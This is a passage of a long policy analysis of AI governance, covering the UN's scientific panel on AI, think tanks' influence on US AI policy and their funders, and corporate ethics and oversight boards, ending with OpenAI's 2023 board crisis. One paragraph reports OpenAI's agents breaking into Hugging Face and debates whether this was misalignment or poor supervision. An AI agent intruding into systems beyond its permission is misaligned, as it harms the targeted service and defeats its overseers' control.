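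There is a reasonable case for including industry scientists. Companies do much of the most advanced research, and a panel without their scientists might misunderstand how they build and test models. The four industry members also can't outvote the other 36. But a company's employee may find it difficult to criticise their employer's products, and other panel members may soften a passage to keep everyone's agreement.

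The other worry is the panel's funding. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that it hadn't published the amounts or conditions of that support, or any declarations of members' interests. They stressed that the missing information was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. The criticism didn't come from opponents of the idea, since one of the group, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

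In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. This is more serious than a missing list of donations, because the panel assesses technology made by both companies. It doesn't prove that a donor changed any finding, and AI investors are unlikely to have wanted the panel's statements about the concentration of power.

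Ressa had answered the general charge in June, when the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest. She distinguished people's interest in the panel's work from interference with it. She said members continually disclose their conflicts to the panel, which strictly limits who can attend meetings or see documents. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

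These are sensible precautions, but outsiders cannot verify them. The panel criticises AI companies for asking the public to trust safety tests that nobody else can check, so it should be willing to publish its members' interests. On the day the members were appointed, Britain urged them to publish their operating procedures.

Governments may also put pressure on the panel. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the panel because it believed the Russian nominee had close links with Russian state institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments were unwilling to leave support for the panel to the UN's technology office, yet that office coordinates the secretariat. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which reduces the risk of such pressure.

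### Does the panel let companies off the hook?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", doesn't mention who sets the systems' objectives. The OECD's 2019 definition described an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The EU's AI Act still includes the idea that someone designed the system. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the panel's omission into their policies.

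The panel should mention people in its definition, since including designers would make it no less scientific. But the rest of the report does account for people. As Salvaggio concedes, it attributes harm from AI persuasion mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Bengio also said at the launch that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that society can change. The definition would do real damage only if a legislature adopted it, and legislators can already copy the OECD's or the EU's.

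A similar dispute followed the panel's first thematic brief, which examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure to align the model with human intentions, when the company had failed to supervise it. The diagnosis affects policy, because misalignment calls for more technical research while poor supervision calls for holding companies liable. Both diagnoses can be true, and a government could require better supervision while scientists work on better models.

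Critics also suspect that the panel's priorities reflect the concerns of its best-known members. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. In their July article, Tucker and colleagues wrote that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. This is overstated, since five of the eight parts of the report's main chapter on evidence deal with the concentration of the industry, neglected languages, unequal influence over AI, false information and human rights. But they also asked the panel to explain how it ranks its topics, which is a good request.

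### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two panels has published two full editions of its report, in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). The British government commissioned it from Bengio and colleagues.

Both editions came out shortly before a government summit, when ministers should have been most likely to read them. According to its press release, the second would inform discussions in New Delhi later that month. Despite this timing, their main subject did not top the agenda in Paris or New Delhi, though the reports may have influenced ministers in private.

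The 2025 edition did reach people who were helping to write a law. After California's governor vetoed the state's first bill on frontier AI, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report of June 2025 cited the Safety Report, and legislators drew on the experts' work for SB 53, which became law that September. The Safety Report's influence was indirect, and probably consisted of giving supporters a respectable source to cite. It can't have supplied the central idea of written safety plans, which was already in the vetoed bill.

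The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for its account of the evidence dilemma and its warning that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Officials who read the same warning in both reports are therefore not seeing two independent confirmations of it.

The UN panel published its first report only in July, so it is too early to call it a failure. Its next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue's second session in May 2027. Governments agreed a climate treaty two years after the IPCC's first assessment, and binding limits on emissions five years after that. The UN's equivalent panel on biodiversity, founded in 2012, published its first global assessment in 2019, and governments agreed new global targets in 2022. If binding rules on AI take seven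 years from the first report, as emissions limits did, governments will adopt them in 2033 based on warnings about 2026 models.

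## How do think tanks affect AI policy, and who pays for them?

Think tanks make the policy recommendations that scientific panels leave to others. In Washington they have proposed thresholds for regulation, helped with an executive order and sent staff into the White House to write AI policy. Their influence is easier to trace than that of Davos or a UN panel because they often publish dated proposals that anyone can compare with the final text. Their funding attracts suspicion because some of their donors have invested in AI companies.

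### How proposals reach officials

Officials who have to write a rule in a few weeks need text more than ideas, so think tanks offer drafts that specify details such as which agency should act and which companies the rule should cover. An official may prefer a different threshold, but changing a number is easier than writing the rule from scratch.

Think tanks also testify before Congress. The three witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on advanced technologies on 19 September 2023 came from the think tanks Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (U.S. Senate, 2023). Testimony is public and dated, so it is good evidence of what a think tank wanted and when.

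Private briefings leave much less evidence, and officials brief think tanks as well as being briefed by them. In the transcript of a public CSIS event, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, the host thanked White House science staff for briefing the think tank that morning. A think tank that knows what officials are planning can propose something close to it, so if the final policy matches the proposal, the officials may have influenced the think tank.

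Some think tanks supply staff to the government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the US government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks, which typically keep paying them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks to work on AI. Officials also leave government for think tanks. Pirate Wires, an opinionated technology outlet, found that most of President Biden's top AI officials had gone on to universities and think tanks.

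Sending staff is probably the most powerful of these methods, because someone who joins the government can write the policy instead of advising on it. Dean Ball worked at the Mercatus Center and then at another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, before he joined the White House in 2025. There he became the organising author of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Statecraft, which interviewed him after he left. MeriTalk reported that he returned to the foundation. In July 2026 he became head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks such moves.

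Think tanks also supply data that officials lack the time or staff to produce. When the White House asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain, it received 10,068 submissions. In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions sent by organisations and put them in a searchable database. An official who used the database would see the submissions through categories that IFP had chosen. IFP hoped policymakers would find the database valuable, but that isn't evidence that any of them used it.

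Finally, a think tank can prepare a proposal and wait for what the political scientist John Kingdon called a "policy window", a moment when an event or election makes a change possible. The centre-left think tank Third Way released an AI agenda for Democratic leaders on the day Trump published his plan (Jones, 2025, *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*). Democrats controlled neither the White House nor Congress, so the agenda was unlikely to become policy soon, but it might still be useful after an election.

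### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, an American research organisation, runs four research centres for the federal government. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had worked on technology at the White House. At a September 2023 hearing, he proposed six measures to protect the public from dangerous AI and engineered diseases (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI six weeks later.

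Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, claimed in a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that the order captured all six proposals (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The order's text doesn't support his claim (Federal Register, 2023).

| What Alstott proposed | What the order's safety section did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report and secure them, and check who uses them for very large training runs | Made owners report large clusters; told the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers | Partial |
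| Require security measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Made companies report their security measures, at the same threshold | Partial |
| Have independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, with the option of holding one back | Made companies report the results of safety tests | Weak |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing similar | None |
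| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, check their customers | Called for standards that include customer checks, which federally funded researchers' suppliers would have to meet | Partial |
| Require screening of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, for example in fragments of more than 50 base pairs | Covered screening in the same standards, without a length | Close |

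The figure of 10²⁶ operations is the best clue that RAND affected the text. Many people wanted rules for the largest models, but few would have arrived independently at the same number. For computing clusters, however, Alstott suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set one of 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs roughly 1 to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, depending on the precision of the numbers. The order's threshold therefore corresponded to between 25,000 and 100,000 chips, and did not cover some clusters that Alstott's would have.

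RAND helped with the order, though accounts differ on how much. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions, whereas Politico reported that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts. Outsiders can't tell which sentences came from RAND without seeing those drafts. Alstott's testimony may have had no effect, because he could have been describing provisions that RAND and the White House were already discussing.

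Biden would probably have issued an order on AI without RAND. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged him to do so immediately. The Center for a New American Security had sent the White House proposals for testing the most capable models, in its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023). AI companies had also promised safety tests in July 2023. RAND more plausibly influenced details such as the threshold than the decision to act.

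Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but parts of it survived elsewhere. California's SB 53 uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Trump's AI Action Plan called for institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and check customers. A think tank that wants a particular safeguard to last may therefore do better to get it into several laws and policies than to rely on one president's order.

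### CSET and chip export controls

Matheny also links RAND's case to the most consequential one, American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. He was the founding director of CSET, which had published research on chip supply chains since 2019. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held senior posts in the Biden White House, where he hired Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based on papers released under the Freedom of Information Act, which document Buchanan's appointment.

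Buchanan worked on the chip restrictions, and Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the policy. The Commerce Department imposed the main controls in October 2022. The records and press reports cover the other steps, but they don't show the most important one, that CSET's research changed the decision. Buchanan may have favoured export controls before he joined CSET. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so some tightening was likely under any president.

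Even so, CSET probably influenced the controls. Officials had to decide which chips were powerful enough to restrict, and few people in government had studied the question, but CSET had trained people who had. This is an inference from who was available, and testing it would require the drafts that agencies exchanged in 2022.

The controls on advanced chips for China have outlasted the administration that introduced them and remain in force in late 2026, although officials have changed which chips can be sold and on what terms. The Washington Examiner reports that Trump "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", but the rule his administration withdrew in May 2025 was a later Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world.

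### What the AI Action Plan took up

The 2025 AI Action Plan is a broader test, because organisations stated what they wanted before the White House wrote it. About 93% of the submissions came from individuals, and about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, many from people worried about artists. The plan doesn't mention copyright, so thousands of people making the same demand had no visible effect on it.

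The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, compared the plan with the 755 submissions from organisations. Organisations asked for AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and industry, and the plan included all three. It did not include a national privacy law or limits on high-risk uses of AI, which were common requests. The plan went further on export controls and chip manufacturing than the submissions generally did.

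IFP found that think tanks' submissions tended to concentrate on security and export controls, though only 194 of the 4,784 recommendations (4%) dealt with export controls. The plan therefore departed from the average submission in a direction that think tanks favoured. They may have persuaded the White House, but it is just as plausible that officials already wanted to be tough on China.

CSET observed that the plan incorporated many of the respondents' recommendations. Organisations had submitted 4,784 recommendations, about 46 for each of the 103 in the plan, so almost any plan would have incorporated many of them.

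Following one unusual idea is a better test of think tanks' influence. In January 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers, in *Secure, Governable Chips*, proposed building security features into AI chips so that governments could enforce rules on their use. CNAS published the report with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track where exported chips end up. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The Action Plan recommended location checks that July. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, told Reuters that the plan "aligns closely" with the bill (TimesLIVE, 2025).

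No public document shows that Cotton's or Foster's staff took the idea from the report, which covered much more than location, but the dates fit and the idea is specific enough that coincidence seems unlikely. Smuggling had also given Congress a separate reason to act. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an enforcement agency with so few resources that stopping smugglers was almost impossible.

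Before a House committee debated the bill, DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argued that compulsory chip tracking would make foreign customers worry about American control of their computers. Recommending location checks does not answer that objection or settle who would pay for the checks.

The Action Plan is still official policy, but it has no legal force of its own. A year after its release, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* judged that most of the 103 recommendations had seen progress, but that delivery on energy, infrastructure, government purchasing and exports was unfinished. Some think tanks can reasonably claim to have contributed to the plan, but their part is hard to separate from the government's because Ball, who organised the writing, had recently been a think-tank researcher himself.

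### A proposal that failed

Alstott's boldest proposal in 2023, which Biden's order left out, was to let the government hold back a frontier model until its developer had fixed its safety problems. He compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches.

The idea of compulsory approval before release returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about AI-driven hacking. The White House was considering an order that would in part require models to be tested and approved before release, according to press reports cited by the advocacy group Encode. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said on television that models might be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Supporters of compulsory approval had a frightening event, a ready proposal and an interested official, which are the conditions a policy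 window is supposed to require.

They still lost, because the order Trump signed in June, which created the voluntary 30-day scheme, explicitly rules out licensing. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), which called the result more favourable to industry. The case shows that a good proposal has little effect when the president doesn't want to require approval.

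Later that month, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 without the regular process of independent assessment that Alstott had wanted. Under such a process, companies would have known in advance what they had to do, and outsiders would have had some way to judge whether the government was right.

Third Way (2026) complained that presidents had built up and torn down the rules for frontier models several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen". It wanted Congress to act instead of leaving AI safety to executive orders. Think tanks like executive orders because they have to persuade only one administration, but the next administration can revoke an order in a day.

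### What larger studies show

Case studies favour successes, because people seldom investigate proposals that disappeared. Studies of thousands of documents avoid that problem, though most cover policy in general rather than AI.

Kim and colleagues traced citations among about 2 million US policy documents published between 1998 and 2021. When government bodies cited a document that drew on scientific research, it came from a think tank more often than from any other kind of source. The other documents they cited usually came from other government bodies. Think tanks seem particularly useful for turning research into something officials can use.

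The same data show a partisan divide. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited their own side more than twice as often as the other. Documents that cited scientific research were less divided by ideology. Relying on research might therefore help think tanks' policies survive a change of government, although the study didn't measure which policies survived.

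Citation counts are a particularly weak measure of think tanks' influence on AI policy. Overton, which maintains a large database of policy documents, warns that its ranking of British think tanks may underrepresent those that work on subjects like defence, where officials deliberate in private. Officials also deliberate in private on much of the American work on AI chips and dangerous models, so a think tank could contribute substantially to a classified memo without gaining any citations.

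Comparing submissions with final rules comes closer to measuring a change. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of American rulemaking, used an AI model to examine 1,000 cases, each pairing a public comment with passages from the proposed and final rules. In 13.8% of cases, the final rule adopted phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the comment's concern in its own words. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and in the rest the comment and the rule only shared a topic.

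Adopted phrasing was more common in passages the agency added after the proposal (26%) than in those it modified (10.8%). An adviser may have a better chance of getting new text added than of changing a sentence officials have already agreed on. The sample covers federal rules and commenters of all kinds, and the study can't rule out that several people suggested the same words.

Dates can also show that a consultation changed nothing. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how three governments used public comments on AI. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The structure and content of the draft were intact, but the government said citizens' feedback had improved it. Australia linked public concerns to particular measures, such as a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. These links don't prove that the comments caused the measures,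 but outsiders can check them.

Officials seem to value the kind of material think tanks produce. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. In their own study of 2,664 comments on federal AI policy, civil society groups, a category that includes many think tanks, cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length.

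Many of those sources were the commenters' own work. More than half of the organisations cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups, made 55% of all self-citations. An official who checks the footnotes may find that several reports supporting a proposal came from the organisation that proposed it.

Reputation also appears to accumulate. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) analysed 230,737 scientific papers cited by international organisations and found that authors already cited in policy documents were much more likely to be cited again. If think tanks work the same way, a new one with a better idea may have less influence than an older, better-connected one.

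### Who pays

The most controversial money comes from philanthropies worried about catastrophic risk, above all Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding, and gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on technology, including the risks of advanced AI. It also funds the Horizon fellowships.

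Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Cruz concluded that AI companies were using think tanks and fellows to shape federal policy from the inside and hold back competitors. His letter is a partisan document in which he also accuses RAND of supporting censorship, and it contains some factual errors. He calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also describes Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Matheny had left in December 2023.

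Still, Cruz had found a real conflict of interest. Matheny sat on the trust, which helps govern Anthropic, while RAND was advising the White House on rules for companies like it. Anthropic said he stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, but Biden had already signed the order by then.

Those accused have responded. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

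Cruz's theory also fits chip controls better than it fits Biden's order. The order required reports from companies that trained the largest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its threshold was several times higher than any existing model had reached, so small companies had little reason to fear the kind of compliance costs that large companies can sometimes afford and small ones can't. Chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic urged Trump to keep them. A donor with a stake in Anthropic stood to gain from the controls, whether or not that was his motive.

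People who made their money in technology have also funded the government's advisers more directly. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarises Politico's reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google head Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in Biden's White House science office. Schmidt had invested heavily in AI companies. This arrangement is harder to defend than Buchanan's, because the staff received private money while they did public work.

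*The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) asserts that industry can capture think tanks in Europe, and that their reports on AI and the environment favour light regulation as a result. That may be true, but the paper doesn't measure it. The think tanks might favour light regulation because the European Commission does, or because they think it works better.

Think tanks get much of their evidence from university researchers, who have similar ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have received money from big technology companies or worked for them. It treats delay as a greater concern than biased findings, since companies in other industries have called for more evidence as a way to postpone regulation.

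Donors who oppose regulation fund think tanks too. The Mercatus Center, where Ball once worked, has long received money from foundations connected to Charles Koch, an industrialist who has campaigned for smaller government for decades. The Action Plan that Ball organised began with a promise to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". If Moskovitz's money raises doubts about Buchanan's independence, Koch's raises the same doubts about Ball's. In both cases, the simplest explanation is that the donor supported people who already agreed with him.

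Governments are also major funders. RAND depends heavily on federal contracts, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials it advises. That could make its advice more timid, a risk that critics of private donors rarely mention.

### Does funding change the conclusions?

Donors often choose people who already share their views, as the Washington Examiner itself notes, so a think tank's conclusions can suit its donors without having been bought. A better test of donor influence would be to compare what the same researchers recommended before and after a grant, or to check whether they ever publish something that costs their donor money.

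Research on other industries gives some grounds for suspicion. Tran and colleagues describe a study of comments on American tobacco rules, in which Hemmerich and others found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed. But tobacco companies had an unusually strong reason to dispute the evidence, and a philanthropist who fears an AI catastrophe has a different motive from a company defending its sales.

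Donors can affect policy by choosing which problems to fund, even if no researcher changes a sentence to please them. If one foundation pays for 50 specialists in AI-assisted bioweapons and nobody pays for specialists in software that wrongly stops people's welfare payments, ministers will hear far more about bioweapons, even if all 50 are completely honest. This influence on the agenda is probably larger than any influence on particular findings, and it applies to every donor with strong views about which problems matter.

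Disclosure helps a little. CNAS names all its donors on its website every year, according to its November 2025 report (CNAS, 2025). RAND goes further for its research publications, naming who paid for each one and putting it through a formal quality review. But testimony isn't a research publication, according to a note in Alstott's testimony, and neither is a private draft for the White House. Once a policy is out, think tanks should publish the drafts they gave officials and name who paid for the work.

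## What have AI companies' ethics boards and oversight bodies decided?

Unlike think tanks, some companies' ethics boards and oversight bodies can do more than advise. Their powers range from giving an opinion four times a year to firing the chief executive. Bodies with more formal power haven't reliably had more influence. An advisory board at Axon, which sells equipment to police, may have helped keep face recognition off the company's body cameras for six years. The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 had to take him back within five days.

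### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The members were unpaid and were due to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Google was free to ignore their advice.

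More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another member withdrew within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or given any advice. The petitioners had no formal power over the council either, but Google depended on its engineers much more than on eight outside advisers.

Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but in practice it relied on internal reviews. Reuters reported in 2021 that, after one such review, Google's cloud division had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might discriminate by race or gender. The reviewers were managers who could refuse the work themselves.

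Other safeguards at Google didn't last. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, but Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2025 the company dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

### Axon's ethics board

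Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its ethics board, set up in 2018, was also purely advisory, but Axon showed the members products it was still developing and let them publish reports. In June 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. The company had its own doubts about accuracy, so it might have waited anyway.

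The board later spent about a year considering a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and voted 8 to 4 against it. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a plan that went well beyond the trial the board had rejected.

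The board objected in public the same day. Axon paused the project three days later, and nine of the 12 members then resigned, saying they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. They had failed as advisers, since Smith had gone ahead despite their vote. Their public objection may have helped persuade Axon to pause the project, though many other people were also attacking the idea.

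Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council and kept its interest in drones, buying a drone company in 2023. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list. Axon called this research rather than a product launch. If the board was responsible for the original decision, it delayed the technology by six years, a larger effect than most advisory bodies can show.

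### Microsoft's reviewers

Microsoft set up its Aether committee in 2017 to advise its leaders on AI ethics. Eric Horvitz, who then ran Microsoft's research labs, told a conference in 2018 that the committee's work had led the company to cut off significant sales and write restrictions into other contracts. He named no customers, so outsiders can't check his claim.

In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes internal rules and reviews "sensitive uses", such as systems that could injure people or cause them to lose a job or a loan. The effects of these reviews are easier to document. When Microsoft released software in 2021 that imitates a person's voice, it limited sales to approved customers who had the speaker's consent. In June 2022 it announced it would withdraw features that were supposed to infer people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Microsoft gave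 up possible sales in both cases, although years of public criticism of face analysis had also given it a reason to withdraw those features.

Microsoft says the office received more than 900 cases from 2019 through 2023, including 300 in 2023. Microsoft hasn't said how many of those products would have gone ahead unchanged without the review.

Microsoft has also disregarded its reviewers' advice. Platformer reported in 2023 that a separate team, Ethics and Society, had warned that Microsoft's image generator could copy living artists' styles and suggested blocking artists' names from prompts. According to employees, Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, though the company says it made other changes in response. Microsoft closed the team that March, when it had about seven members, down from roughly 30 in 2020.

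Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had used the unreleased GPT-4 in a test of Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it.

Reviewers may also not know what customers do. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, after another review, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. Journalists had supplied the decisive information. Microsoft's 2025 report on responsible AI still describes the office and its reviews of sensitive uses.

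### DeepMind and AlphaFold

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never published the board's members or decisions. DeepMind was more open about its health business. In 2016 it appointed unpaid outside reviewers, who published annual reports and had a budget to commission their own investigations. The panel ended because of a reorganization, after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the health business.

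DeepMind's best-documented internal review was of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists wanted access, but some people worried that the tool might help someone design a toxin. DeepMind's review committee considered the release, and the company consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and a free database of predictions, which it expanded to about 200 million proteins a year later.

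DeepMind says its principles and review process shaped the release. That is plausible, but nobody has published the pre-review plan, so it is hard to tell what changed. The episode is good evidence of careful deliberation, but it does little to show that the committee would have stopped a release DeepMind badly wanted.

AlphaFold 3 was a harder test, because a sister company planned to use it to develop drugs. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, but in May 2024 it released only a website with limits on use. Many scientists protested that they couldn't check the results. Six months later DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the trained model. Commercial interests and outside protest probably influenced these decisions at least as much as internal ethics review did. By 2025 DeepMind's main review body was its Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two company executives.

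### Meta's Oversight Board

When Meta's Oversight Board rules that a post on Facebook or Instagram should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Ethics boards almost never have this kind of power. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has to respond, normally within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations. Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022.

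The ruling on Donald Trump shows how the board's binding power works. Facebook suspended him indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and referred the case to the board. That May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty. It required the company to choose a proper penalty within six months. Facebook changed the suspension to two years, and Meta let Trump return in early 2023.

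The board still depended on Facebook for information. It asked 46 questions in the Trump case, and Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two others. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether Facebook's design had amplified Trump's posts, which mattered more for public safety than what happened to one account.

Meta's record on the board's recommendations is less clear. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board had made since 2021. In its regular tracking, the board has distinguished recommendations that Meta has proved it carried out from those where Meta only reports progress or says it was already doing the work. A single percentage doesn't show that difference, and a clearer help page counts the same in it as a new rule on hate speech.

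One recommendation dealt directly with AI. In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on a misleadingly edited video of Joe Biden. It let the video stay up but called Meta's rule on manipulated media incoherent, because the rule covered only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they hadn't said. The board wanted Meta to label such material more widely instead of removing it. In April Meta announced that it would do so and credited the board. The day after the ruling, Meta had already announced plans to label AI-made images, so the board probably influenced the scope of the policy more than the decision to use labels.

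Meta can also change its policies without asking the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised the changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effects on human rights, but it couldn't reverse them. The board's rulings are binding on individual posts, where Meta can easily comply, but the board has no power over whether Meta releases an AI model.

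### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more authority. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company's business and whose mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity. They apparently had no duty to make money for investors, whom OpenAI had told to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes in detail what happened when they used this authority.

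OpenAI's directors didn't always know what the company was doing. They learned about the release of ChatGPT only after it happened. According to The Wall Street Journal, Altman told them that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Worries about safety apparently contributed, though personal conflicts may have too. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, found out only moments before the public did. It and other investors pressed for his return. When the company's chief strategy officer told the directors they couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

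The directors appointed a new interim chief executive on 19 November, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman. On 22 November the board gave in. Of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

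### Why legal power wasn't enough

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, but its orders were effective only if employees would rather obey them than leave. Many employees had money at stake, because an investor was about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft had offered to hire them, and it already had rights to use OpenAI's technology.

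If the directors had refused to back down, they would have kept OpenAI's name and legal structure while most of its staff built similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. Their last resort was to let the company collapse, but this was a weak threat because the work would have continued. The case illustrates the theory that an ethics office has power only if the company would struggle without it, since OpenAI could replace its directors in days but could not replace its engineers that quickly.

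Investors can influence a company by refusing to provide more money, though they usually can't take back what they have already put in. In 2025 SoftBank made new funding for OpenAI conditional on the company replacing a structure that capped investors' profits. A partner that supplies computers can also slow a company down without casting a vote.

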